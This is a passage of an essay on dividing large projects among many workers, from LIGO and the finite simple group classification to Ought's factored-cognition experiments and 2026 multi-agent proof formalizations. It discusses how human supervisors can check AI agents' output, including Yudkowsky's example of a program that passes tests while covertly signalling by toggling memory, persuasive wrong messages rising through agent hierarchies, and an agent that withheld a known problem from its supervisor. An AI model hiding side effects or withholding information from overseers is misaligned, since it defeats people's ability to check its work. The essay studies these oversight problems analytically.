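Assembly has gone better lately. In July 2026 engineers installed the sixth of the nine sectors almost six months ahead of the new schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They lowered the seventh between two others in late November, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side, and the last two should be in place by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Pietro Barabaschi, the director-general since 2022,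 had previously worked on the other side of the difficult relationship that Madia's team described. He became acting head of the European agency in 2015, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. His experience may have helped, but the recent nine-year extension should also make it easier to stay ahead of schedule.

### LIGO under new management

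LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, got into a different kind of trouble and recovered. Gravitational waves are ripples in space from events such as collisions between black holes. LIGO detects them by using lasers to compare the lengths of two four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes these lengths by much less than the width of a proton. The parts of such a sensitive instrument are hard to design separately, because noise from the laser, the mirrors or the wires that hold the mirrors can spoil the same measurement.

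The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, told the story of LIGO in *Gravity's Shadow* (2004). From 1984 Ronald Drever and Kip Thorne at Caltech and Rainer Weiss at MIT led the project together. They had to agree on every important decision and often could not. In 1987 Caltech put Rochus Vogt in sole charge, at the urging of the National Science Foundation, which funded the work. Vogt settled the main features of the design and helped persuade Congress to fund it. But he wanted a small team that outsiders would leave alone, and he resisted the detailed plans and reports that the foundation expected for such an expensive project. He also fell out with Drever, who was forced off the project in 1992.

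Barry Barish, a particle physicist, replaced Vogt in 1994. He had led the design of a detector for the Superconducting Super Collider until Congress cancelled the collider, and he brought in Gary Sanders, his project manager there. They hired more engineers, drew up a full budget and schedule for LIGO, and got the foundation to agree to a cost about 40% higher than in the earlier plan. In 1997 Barish separated the laboratory that built and ran the instruments from a wider collaboration that scientists at other universities could join.

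LIGO had had a single director for seven years when Barish arrived, so that was evidently not enough. Vogt could make decisions, but he had too few people to work out their consequences across a large construction project, and he did not want many more. Barish and Sanders knew less than their staff about gravitational waves, but they knew from particle physics how to find out whether several groups of specialists were building things that would work together. In a later article with Sanders, Collins called this "referred expertise", meaning experience in one science that helps a manager judge work in another.

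The change was hard on some of the scientists. A group at Caltech had spent years on a prototype with arms 40 metres long, and its members thought they needed to understand it better before anyone settled the design of the full-sized instruments. The new managers had a schedule to keep, and several of the group left. The group's case was reasonable, since nobody had built an instrument like this before, and Collins took their objections seriously.

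It is hard to say how much of the recovery was due to the reorganisation. Barish also had a larger budget, and the collapse of the collider had left experienced people looking for work just when he needed them. The foundation was also patient. He had told it that the first instruments might detect nothing and it should expect to pay for better ones. The first instruments ran from 2002 to 2010 and found no waves. Their replacements detected one on 14 September 2015, within days of being switched on for their first full run.

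## The argument from big science to short AI tasks, premise by premise

Barry Barish rescued LIGO partly by hiring people who could tell whether the specialists' work would fit together. Factored cognition is a proposal for solving problems with much less of that understanding, and Ought ran several experiments to test the limits of this approach.

### Ought's proposal

Ought starts with the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. Suppose you could also hand tasks to 100 assistants during that time. Each is a copy of you who also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get the answer immediately. You could then answer harder questions. If every assistant also had 100 assistants, the next layer would contain 10,000 assistants and the one after that a million. Ought asks which problems, if any, would still be out of reach.

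Ought was interested in this because of how AI systems learn. An AI system can learn to imitate records of what people do, and it is much easier to record what people do with thousands of small questions than how one scientist thinks over ten years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on Ought's board, had made this part of a plan for building AI systems that are more capable than people but still try to do what people want. Ought gave a related reason in a later tutorial, which was that people who understand how a task divides can supervise each step of the reasoning instead of only judging the final result.

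For this to work, the subtasks should be self-contained. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) defines a self-contained subtask as one that somebody can solve without knowing anything about the wider problem. Someone working on part of a physics problem, for example, need not know that it involves physics. General Groves withheld any information that a job did not require, but the staff at Oak Ridge discovered that some jobs required a lot of it. Ought's hypothesis is that people can divide complex problems so well that no single job requires much information. The most ambitious form of the hypothesis covers practically every important problem that people solve by thinking.

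### Experiments with people

In the autumn of 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a game called Relay for Ought. A player worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the puzzle. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require a short program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. In Relay, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four.

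This result is less discouraging than it sounds. Forty-eight hours across 40 puzzles averages 72 minutes each, and many puzzles got much less, so one person would probably have left some unfinished too. Most players had little practice, and some might not have solved the puzzles alone. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced.

Individual puzzles are more informative. The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent up to seven hours on one puzzle. One line of their program set the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished, because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find it. One player remembered opening ten pages of notes that took the whole turn to read. Turns went best when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for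 prime numbers, which a programmer can do without understanding the puzzle. Finding a bug often required understanding both the puzzle and the code, so it was harder to divide among the players than writing the program.

Ought's other early experiments used a tree of questions. Ought (2018) describes seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants, who mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. A participant usually had 90 seconds to answer a question or break it into smaller ones for other people. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, about twelve times as long, so they finished only a few. Deciding who should work on what was also harder for a person than Ought had expected, even for questions about a short text, and Ought wrote a program to do it. The researchers were reluctant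 to draw conclusions from these trials, and thought factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

A later experiment tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only one step of it. Ought (2020) asked experts to read film reviews by Roger Ebert and make claims about them that were clearly true or clearly false. An expert supported each claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined it. The judges never saw the review. Ought counted a claim as true only if the judges accepted every step of the argument for it.

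Before they saw any argument, the judges could only guess. With two-level arguments, Ought accepted 11 of 49 claims, and 10 of the 11 were true. But it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought chose how strict to be after seeing the results, and under two other settings only 60% of the accepted claims were true.

Requiring every step to pass makes long arguments hard to accept, even when they are sound. If judges accept a sound step 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a sound argument of four steps will pass 66% of the time (0.9⁴) and one of twenty steps only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Dividing an argument into smaller steps therefore helps only if the judges also become more reliable at each step.

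Ought then used a fixed setting to examine the mistakes. Nine false claims passed, and for eight of them the judges had not noticed that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The argument showed that the reviewer had emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but his excitement was about its artistic treatment of history. The expert rebutting the claim could only quote the review, and so could not point out what the argument had left out.

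### The argument from big science

Someone who finds these experiments discouraging might take heart from the Manhattan Project, the Human Genome Project and CERN. The argument would go as follows:

1. Large projects have solved problems that no individual could have solved.
2. Most of the people in them did bounded tasks without seeing the whole.
3. A few integrators were enough to join the results.
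4. AI systems can do bounded tasks whose results people can check.
5. People can be the integrators.

People could therefore solve hard problems by dividing them among AI systems and keeping the overall goal for themselves.

This proposal is more modest than Ought's because it keeps a human integrator. The person at the top of Ought's tree might see only a question and the answers to a few smaller questions, and could even ask the tree how to divide the original question. None of the three projects worked like that, so their success would support this proposal more than it would support Ought's.

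### Problems that divide and problems that don't

The large projects solved problems that no individual could have solved, although these examples were chosen from successes. But a problem can be too big for one person because it takes too much work or because it takes too much understanding. Reading 3 billion letters of DNA mostly takes a lot of work. Joining the pieces took more understanding, and one person, Jim Kent, wrote the program that did it.

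John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher and critic of factored cognition, accepts that many problems divide well. Assembly lines show this, as do markets in which buyers can easily replace one product with another. But he objects that Ought's plan requires nearly everything to divide, so a single subproblem that doesn't can defeat it. The history suggests an answer for the modest proposal, which is to give that subproblem whole to one capable worker for as long as it takes. Anyone who insists on ten-minute tasks can't use this answer.

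### How small the pieces were

Some workers in these projects, such as the hand-computing group at Los Alamos and the calutron operators at Oak Ridge, had very short tasks and knew very little, but they followed procedures that other people had already worked out. Those people had much more time. The Los Alamos chemists spent many months learning to purify plutonium, and some ATLAS panels compared designs for one or two years. Their tasks were bounded too, but they were experts and had time to learn things that their instructions left out.

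An engineer who replied to Wentworth said that on his teams of about ten people, everyone constantly explained things to everyone else, until they all understood much of the same material. They needed this shared knowledge because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm. He thought the project would collapse if a company replaced the ten people with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time. Tuertscher and colleagues found similar overlapping knowledge at ATLAS.

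Wentworth believes the Relay game failed for the same reason. A player told him that progress mostly didn't accumulate, and that puzzles got solved when one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and did the whole puzzle in a single turn. If so, dividing the work contributed nothing. But Goldhaber and Evans describe a puzzle that players solved by quickly building on each other's work, so the player's account can't be true of every puzzle.

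Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, had raised a more basic difficulty in 2018, in a written exchange with Christiano. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic. They are clever enough to learn algebra in a day, but each works for only one day. Yudkowsky asked how a succession of such people could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training AI systems that depends on fairly advanced calculus. They might carry out the steps of a larger program without understanding it, as a clerk can follow rules for manipulating symbols in a language he cannot read. But then the understanding would be in the program, which somebody would have to supply.

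Christiano replied that he expected even people with little time to reach good enough answers eventually. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how far thinking can be divided, and he wanted to test this on simple tasks where they expected different results. Ought's experiments were a start, but their tasks were much easier than inventing a new method. Ought also stopped the Relay experiments without finding out whether practised teams would do better.

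Yudkowsky's example fits today's AI systems less well than it fits his one-day workers. An AI system given a 20-minute task already knows calculus and much of the published science that a specialist would know. It does not know what the other workers on the project discovered yesterday, but someone can give it their notes. Ten pages of notes used up a Relay player's whole turn, but an AI system can read that many in seconds. The difficulty remains for a new idea that nobody has managed to write down clearly, or that takes more than 20 minutes to work out from the notes.

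The person in charge also has less reason to keep AI workers ignorant. Groves feared that his workers would talk to spies. A company may have secrets too, but it can usually tell every agent what the project is for and how its task affects the others. If an agent does a short task badly because it didn't know how the task fit into the project, explaining that may fix the problem. But someone must still know which facts are relevant, and the officers at Oak Ridge did not.

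### How many integrators

The Manhattan Project and ATLAS needed many integrators, so the claim that a few were enough is true only if it counts just the famous ones. Groves and Oppenheimer relied on Conant, DuPont's managers and dozens of group leaders. At ATLAS, hundreds of physicists knew enough about a neighbouring part of the detector to object to a bad plan.

*How to partition teams to move fast?*, an online debate about dividing work, describes how Boeing designed its 777 airliner in the 1990s. Boeing had up to 240 design teams of 40 people. Alan Mulally, who ran the project, called himself its "chief integrator", but he could not keep track of so many teams. Each team therefore had an integration manager, who tracked how its changes would affect other teams and called a meeting when changes clashed. That makes about one integrator for every 40 people, and the other 39 could also talk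 to one another.

The same debate quotes a study of industrial projects that cost more than a billion dollars. Its author says the size of the central team depends more on the number of subprojects than on cost. Adding a second identical gas plant to a project requires no more central staff, but splitting a chemical complex into two subprojects adds ten or twelve people. Cutting a project into thousands of short tasks should therefore require more integration than cutting it into a few large ones, unless the tasks are nearly identical or barely affect each other.

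One debater wants managers to divide work at narrow interfaces, where the two sides have little to agree on. The other replies that a manager's first attempt will fail, and that the manager will then push people to behave as if it had succeeded. A reader adds that the problem determines where the narrow interfaces are, so a manager has to discover them. ATLAS's experience supports both replies, since its groups soon had to change the interfaces they first agreed on.

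Wentworth draws a similar lesson from working in companies. He thinks that good interfaces and people who can coordinate others are scarce, and that this limits what any bureaucracy can do, including one made of AI systems. Other researchers objected that employees compete for credit and promotion, whereas many copies of one AI system could share the same goal. A company also has to train every new employee to cooperate, but once one copy has a good procedure, every copy can have it. Wentworth answered that he had worked in startups where about 20 people mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. The physicists on OPERA presumably all wanted a correct result too, but that didn't help them notice the loose fibre.

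### Which results people can check

AI systems can do bounded tasks with checkable results. For example, AI agents wrote Axiom Math's computer-checked proof. But a hard project also contains tasks whose results are much harder to judge. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded Ought, gave the example of advising someone whether to have a particular medical procedure. No simple measure shows whether the advice was good, and researchers knew how to train AI systems only when they had such a measure or could easily judge the answers. The choice of which of two detector designs to develop is similarly hard to judge.

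Even a good test may cover only part of what matters. Yudkowsky pointed out that you can easily check whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube by running it, but it is much harder to check whether the program also does something else, such as secretly sending out radio signals by switching the computer's memory on and off. Christiano agreed that this was a serious problem. He hoped that a more capable AI system, with access to the inner workings of the one that wrote the program, could find out what else the program did, but he considered this a hard problem too.

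A result can have unwanted side effects even if nobody had bad intentions. The binary ice that ATLAS's engineers proposed would have passed any test of cooling.

In a more ordinary example from software, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had people read code that AI agents had written. The readers looked for five kinds of fault, including missing functions, inadequate tests and poor documentation, and found problems that automatic scoring had missed. Newer agents probably make fewer such mistakes, but an automatic test can still detect only what its author thought to measure.

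Wentworth thinks the problem is much older than AI. A business owner who needs a contract doesn't know the law, and her lawyer doesn't know exactly what she wants. He expects them to produce a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer would, and he notes that people have had centuries and plenty of financial reasons to solve this. The owner is in the same position as the daughter with the wild mushrooms. She can ask a second lawyer to look for faults, and AI systems make second opinions much cheaper. But if the two lawyers disagree, she still has to decide whom to believe.

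### A day of checking

Suppose that people can judge every result, and that one of them supervises 100 agents. Each agent finishes a task every 20 minutes, so in eight hours they return 2,400 results (100 × 3 × 8). If a person needs two minutes to check each one, the checking takes 4,800 minutes, or 80 hours. The supervisor would need nine colleagues to get through it in a day. In general, if N agents each take T minutes over a task and a person takes c minutes to check it, the number of people who must check all day is

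N × c/T

If 100 agents work on 20-minute tasks and each result takes two minutes to check, checking keeps ten people busy (100 × 2/20). Longer tasks reduce the number of people needed only if checking time grows more slowly than task length. With four-hour tasks, the agents would return only 200 results in an eight-hour day, but ten people would still be busy all day if each result took 24 minutes to check.

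The supervisor could reduce her reading load in several ways. Suppose that 48 of the 2,400 results, or 2%, are wrong, and that a person who reads a wrong result always recognises it, although the judges in Ought's experiment were much less reliable than that. She could read a random 5% of the results, or she could use an automatic check that flags 240 results, including 36 of the wrong ones, and read those.

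| What the supervisor reads | Results read | Hours | Wrong results found, on average | Wrong results left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,400 | 80 | 48 | 0 |
| A random 5% | 120 | 4 | 2.4 | 45.6 |
| Whatever the automatic check flags | 240 | 8 | 36 | 12 |
| Flagged results and a random 5% of the rest | 348 | 11.6 | 36.6 | 11.4 |

Checking a sample of results helps estimate how often the agents go wrong, as it did with the genome centres. But a 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing a single bad result, which matters if one bad result can ruin the project, as one bad joint wrecked part of the Large Hadron Collider.

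The automatic check reduces the day's reading to what one person can manage. It misses twelve wrong results of a kind its author did not anticipate, and also reading a 5% sample of the rest will probably not catch any of them. The supervisor will have no time for anything else that day.

Another option is to repeat the work, which is much more practical with AI systems than with people. Groves could not ask three companies to build each factory and compare the results. If three agents do every task separately, the 100 agents complete about 800 different tasks a day instead of 2,400, and the supervisor reads the results only when the three disagree. If each agent is wrong 2% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 47 tasks (1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, of 800). Reading these results takes just over an hour and a half, and almost no wrong results get through.

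However, copies of the same AI system often make the same mistake, for example because an instruction is ambiguous. If that happens on 1% of the tasks, all three agents will agree on eight wrong answers, and nobody will look at them. OPERA had this problem when it repeated its measurement with the same fibre and clock. Using AI systems from different companies, or asking them to use different methods, should make shared mistakes rarer, much as ATLAS and CMS guarded against them by using different detectors. The comparison also works only if the supervisor can tell whether two answers agree, which is easy for numbers but hard for designs.

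None of these sums includes checking how the results fit together. The 2,400 results form about 2.9 million pairs (2,400 × 2,399/2). Most pairs will be unrelated, especially if the supervisor has divided the work well. But if only one pair in a thousand needs attention, and each takes two minutes, that adds another 96 hours. An agent could do much of this checking too, and would then be taking over part of the integrator's job.

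### What nobody asked about

Some of the most useful warnings in these projects came from people whose task did not include giving them, such as Segrè at Oak Ridge and the scientist who wrote to ATLAS's muon panel. A worker given a bounded task with a stated result has no obvious place to report such a warning, and a worker who has never seen another part of the project is unlikely to give one.

A supervisor can at least tell AI agents to report anything odd, and the agents will not worry, as Babcock did at Oak Ridge, about quarrelling with the people they have to work with. But the supervisor then has to read the reports. If one in ten of the 2,400 results comes with a remark that takes a minute to read, reading all the remarks will take four hours, and many will be unimportant.

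She could ask another agent to pick out the important ones. But Wentworth warned that in a large tree of workers, some will send up an answer that sounds urgent and convincing but is wrong, and the workers above them will choose which messages to pass on. If they tend to choose the most persuasive ones, the messages that reach the top may be very persuasive whether or not they are true. This can happen even if every worker is honest. It seems less likely where someone can check a claim against what actually happens, as Wheeler could at Hanford.

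Yudkowsky made the related point about control that a group of good people will not necessarily do good work together if none of them knows what the work is for. Christiano replied that his plan did not rely on good parts making a good whole. He thought an AI system goes wrong because something in it searches for a harmful result, for instance because that result wins approval, and he hoped to combine weaker systems without introducing such a search. The modest proposal relies instead on the human integrator, who can keep the project to its purpose only as far as she understands what the combined results will do.

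The supervisor must also be able to change the plan, as Oppenheimer did when the plutonium gun failed. Agents make such changes easier. If she discovers at noon that she has divided the problem badly, she may have to discard 1,200 results, but the agents can replace them by the end of the day, whereas people at Los Alamos had spent a year on the gun. To discover the mistake, though, she must have spent some of the morning thinking about the problem as a whole, and checking one result every two minutes would have left her no time for that.

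## Who integrates when the workers are AI agents

A person who supervises 100 agents could free most of her day by having another agent divide the problem and join the results. Several groups tried this in 2026, mostly in mathematics, where a computer can check the outcome. Their projects differ in who did the integrator's jobs of noticing connections, changing how the problem was divided, carrying knowledge and settling conflicts. In a *human-led* project, people divide the work and join the results. In a *delegated* project, a person sets the goal and may comment along the way, but AI agents divide the work and join the results. In an *unattended* project, nobody takes part between the question and the result.

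Mathematicians divided the proof of the classification of the finite simple groups among themselves, and Axiom Math's computer-checked version followed that proof. The classification therefore allows an unusual comparison between people and agents.

### How mathematicians divided the classification

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing any two in a row gives another in the collection, and each can be undone. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists every finite simple group. There are 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

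The hard part was to show that the list is complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a strategy for identifying a simple group from a small part of it, which Richard Brauer emphasised in a 1954 lecture. He would pick a transformation that cancels itself when repeated, like a half-turn of the cube, and study the transformations that give the same result whether they come before or after it. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group contains such a transformation, except for the most elementary kind of group. Mathematicians could therefore use Brauer's strategy on all the rest and divide the cases among themselves.

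A proof by contradiction joined the cases. Mathematicians supposed that some simple group was missing from the list and considered the smallest such group. Any simple group inside it was smaller and therefore already on the list, so they knew a great deal about what the missing group could look like. If every case led to a contradiction, the list was complete. A mathematician could use a colleague's theorem without following its proof, but a single unfinished case would leave the classification unproved, so someone had to keep track of all the cases.

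Daniel Gorenstein took on this job. In lectures at the University of Chicago in 1972, he set out a 16-step program for finishing the proof. Unlike Groves, he could not order anyone to work on a step. He had to interest other mathematicians in the problems and rely on what they told him about their progress.

Gorenstein probably understood the structure of the proof better than anyone, but in 1983 he announced that it was complete when it was not. He believed that another mathematician, Geoffrey Mason, had dealt with the large case of quasithin groups, but Mason had left his manuscript of about 800 pages unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages.

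The whole proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker treat it as a chance to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics. Both were necessary because so few people could read so much of it. Aschbacher, Smith, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon later wrote a 350-page overview, from which a reader could learn how the parts of the proof relate to one another without working through them all.

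### Axiom's 24 days

On 1 October 2026 Axiom Math began translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Its staff had to plan the work first. According to Huxiu's *AI Completes the Largest Mathematical Proof in Human History* (2026), a Chinese account of the project, engineers and mathematicians divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the plan they gave the agents. The plan drew on 139 papers and books.

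The first agents started the next day, and eventually dozens worked at once. Lead agents divided the harder arguments further, while others searched for existing results or wrote Lean code. When an agent needed a result that nobody had proved yet, it passed the job of proving it to another agent. By 10 October the agents had proved that the Monster is simple. The one serious difficulty in joining the pieces was that the agents wrote code faster than Lean could recheck everything that depended on it, so Axiom's engineers had to build a system for storing and sharing the results of earlier checks. The finished proof has 43.1 million lines.

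The agents also recorded hundreds of faults in the published proof. Most were misprints, errors in tables or missing conditions, but Axiom lists 34 as noteworthy. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps mathematicians infer what a whole group is from its subgroups. Axiom had chosen to follow John Walter's 1986 proof. Walter claimed that a certain operation, applied to groups in a particular family, always produces groups in that family. The agents found a counterexample, PSL₂(49), for which the operation produces a group that the family explicitly excludes.

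After the agents noticed that a part did not fit, Axiom's staff could have switched to a newer version of the classification, but this would have meant translating many more results. Instead they consulted Lyons and Solomon, who had both worked on the original proof and had known the subject for fifty years. The mathematicians devised a new route using a theory that Solomon had developed in 1976, and the agents proved the new theorem it required. An agent might have found the same route eventually, but in this case the repair depended on people who understood the proof as a whole.

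The agents also inherited the way the problem was divided. By 2026 the published proof showed which cases to separate and what each one needed. Nobody could have written Axiom's list of milestones in 1954, because most of the theorems on it did not exist and mathematicians had not yet found all the groups. The 24 days measure how fast agents can carry out a very detailed plan and repair its small faults, not how fast they could devise one.

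Even this plan was incomplete. Axiom's page for the finished proof lists 715 papers and books, about five times as many as the plan did, so the team seems to have discovered many of the dependencies as it worked.

A group led from Tsinghua University in Beijing had tried to get an AI system to find the dependencies itself. Han (2026), in *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code*, describes the group's system, *FormaTheoria* (2026), which starts from the original books and articles and works out which results rest on which. It works on independent tasks in parallel but makes changes one at a time if they could affect the whole proof. This was 4.2 times faster than doing everything in sequence. The system records failed approaches to avoid repeating them, and stops to ask a person about doubtful points. Between January and August 2026 it proved four of the theorems that the classification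 needs, including Feit and Thompson's. The longest chain of dependencies in its network of results had 458 levels. The system recovered much of the decomposition without a human list of tasks, but only because mathematicians had already written the proof.

### Agents that divide the work themselves

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave agents running its model Claude a similar task, translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Dozens of agents took 11 days to write the Lean version. Anthropic's only mathematical guidance was occasional remarks about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

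The first attempts failed because the agents, coordinating through their own notes and memories, lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). Prove2Me is a platform from Columbia University that keeps a graph of the theorems in a project, linking each statement to the smaller statements from which it follows. After Anthropic moved the same agents to this platform, they could look up which statements were still unproved and ready for work, and they finished the job. At Los Alamos, the Governing Board and Coordinating Council had spent many hours in meetings finding out this kind of thing.

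The agents took over much of the integrator's work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline with excerpts from their reasoning. On the fourth day, one agent checked another's estimate that a lemma, or intermediate theorem, would take a few days. It found that the proof depended on a theorem by Kenneth Ribet, which was expected to take months. The agent had noticed a connection between two parts of the project, much as Wheeler and Babcock did at Hanford.

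The estimates were also often too long. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an argument that the agents finished that evening. Another step, estimated to take weeks, took two hours and sixteen minutes, mainly because a proof from a few days earlier already contained the hard part. These mistakes did little damage because an agent that finished early could take another statement from the graph, whereas a factory that receives parts three weeks early may have nowhere to put them.

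Anthropic then repeated the experiment with less help. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents, one leader and 999 helpers, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. They coordinated through an ordinary shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. No researcher steered them, though the software sent the leader 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining. The new proof was one-seventh as long as the original and took a third as many tokens, the word fragments that language models produce.

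Nobody intervened after this run began, but its instructions were long. They contained the final theorem, 59 intermediate statements on the way to it, the definitions those statements used and 47 lemmas that the earlier team had proved. People can leave agents to work alone if they put more of the plan into the instructions beforehand.

The table compares the four attempts for which all the figures are known.

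| Project | What people contributed | Workers | Time | Who or what checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, by hand | Everything | About 100 mathematicians | About 50 years | Other mathematicians |
| Classification, in Lean | Milestones, tasks and a repair | Dozens of agents | 24 days | Lean |
| Fermat, August 2026 | The goal and some priorities | Dozens of agents | 11 days | Lean |
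| Fermat, repeated | The goal, 59 milestones and 47 lemmas | 1,000 agents | 28.7 hours | Lean |

All three projects that used agents translated proofs people had already found. Proving new results would be a better test of whether agents can work out for themselves how to divide a problem.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof in Lean on 20 November 2026. The next day, the Associated Press reported it as a claim in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after several independent checks. In an account quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced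 me near the finish line". The project was human-led at the start and became more delegated as it went on, so a single label would be misleading.

An earlier attempt suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a member of staff had challenged Claude to tackle the Riemann hypothesis that summer, and Claude failed, although it improved a known result on a related problem. But Claude may also have become much better at mathematics by November, and nobody has published an unguided attempt with the later model, so it is hard to say how much his guidance added.

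On 16 October, an internal version of Claude found the core algorithm behind another discovery without human input. The discovery concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n switches can be set on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time this takes grows exponentially with n in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproves that assumption. The o(n) in the title stands for a quantity that becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows, so the time grows more slowly than any true exponential.

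Anthropic posted the paper with the label "Human understanding: some parts". Nielsen had predicted a discovery that many people would understand together, though none of them would understand all of it alone. In this case the theorem had been proved, but people had so far understood only parts of it, even collectively.

The 3-SAT algorithm may not have needed much division of labour, since one agent can sometimes find an argument short enough to work out alone. OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, involved far more workers. According to the company's figures in noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, about 10,000 agents worked at a time, taking 88 hours from launch to solution and another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. If all 10,000 worked for all 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours between them, or about a century.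 They produced 130 billion tokens, which would take a person more than 700 years to read at 250 words a minute, so no one could have combined the results by reading them all.

### Why proof checkers and tests make joining easier

Suppose one agent proves a theorem on the assumption that lemmas A and B are true, while two others prove A and B. The first agent needs the exact statements of A and B, but not their proofs. Those statements are the interface between the agents, and Lean checks each proof and rejects any that does not match them, with no margin of error. The contractors who made ITER's vacuum vessel, by contrast, had to agree on margins of error as well as shapes, and the steel could still warp.

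A proof also has no side effects on other proofs. ATLAS's engineers had to worry about one part of the detector interfering with another, but an agent can replace the proof of A with one ten times as long without affecting the proof of B. This removes most of the connections that an integrator would otherwise have to look for.

Errors can remain even when each piece has been checked separately. One agent could prove A by assuming B while another proves B by assuming A. Each proof would pass on its own, but together they would establish neither A nor B. Prove2Me checked theorems one at a time, so after the agents finished, Anthropic had the full set of 29,511 theorems recompiled and checked that no dependencies were circular. It also checked that the final theorem's statement matched the standard one, because Lean can confirm that a statement has been proved, but a person or another program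 has to confirm that it is the intended statement.

That comparison is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated in one line, but it takes more work when the definitions are long. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that AI models compared the Lean proof for the 3-SAT paper with the printed one. The comparison matters less for the truth of what Lean checked than for whether the printed paper describes the same thing.

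Lean also does not flag an open lemma that is false. It rejects every attempted proof, but it rejects bad proofs of true lemmas too, so a team could spend days trying to prove something impossible. Lean made finished work easy to combine, but Anthropic's agents still had to judge which work was worth starting, so they usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a lemma, but another showed it was false by computing a case that the first had only argued about. They caught the mistake before any agent had written a proof that relied on the lemma.

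Software developers use tests for much the same purpose. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Someone who translates a program, like someone who translates a proof, inherits its division into parts. The old version also provides a standard, because the new one should respond to any input in the same way.

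Tests miss more than proof checkers do, and they can also be hard to divide, as a project to build a C compiler shows. A compiler turns a program's text into instructions a computer can run. *Parallel Claude Agents Build Linux-Compiling C Compiler* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines across 2,000 sessions, for $20,000. Each agent claimed a task by creating a file that marked it as taken, and the program Git merged their changes.

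This worked well while there were hundreds of small tests, since each agent could fix a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux operating system, a single enormous test. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's repairs. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher in charge, solved this by compiling most of Linux with an existing compiler and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve those files, so different agents could look for different bugs. Carlini wrote none of the compiler himself, but he saw that the earlier way of dividing the work no longer suited the problem and found another.

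### How teams of agents fail

Research on failures suggests which of an integrator's jobs agents do badly. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues first examined five popular systems on more than 150 tasks, such as writing programs and solving mathematical problems. Human experts read records of the agents' work and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Some came from poor instructions or team design, others from agents working at cross purposes, and the rest from inadequate checking of the result.

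In one of their examples, a supervising agent told another to log in to a service with an email address. The second agent read in the documentation that the login needed a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor. It used the email address anyway, and the login failed. The daughter planning the dinner had the same trouble with the cake that needed time to cool.

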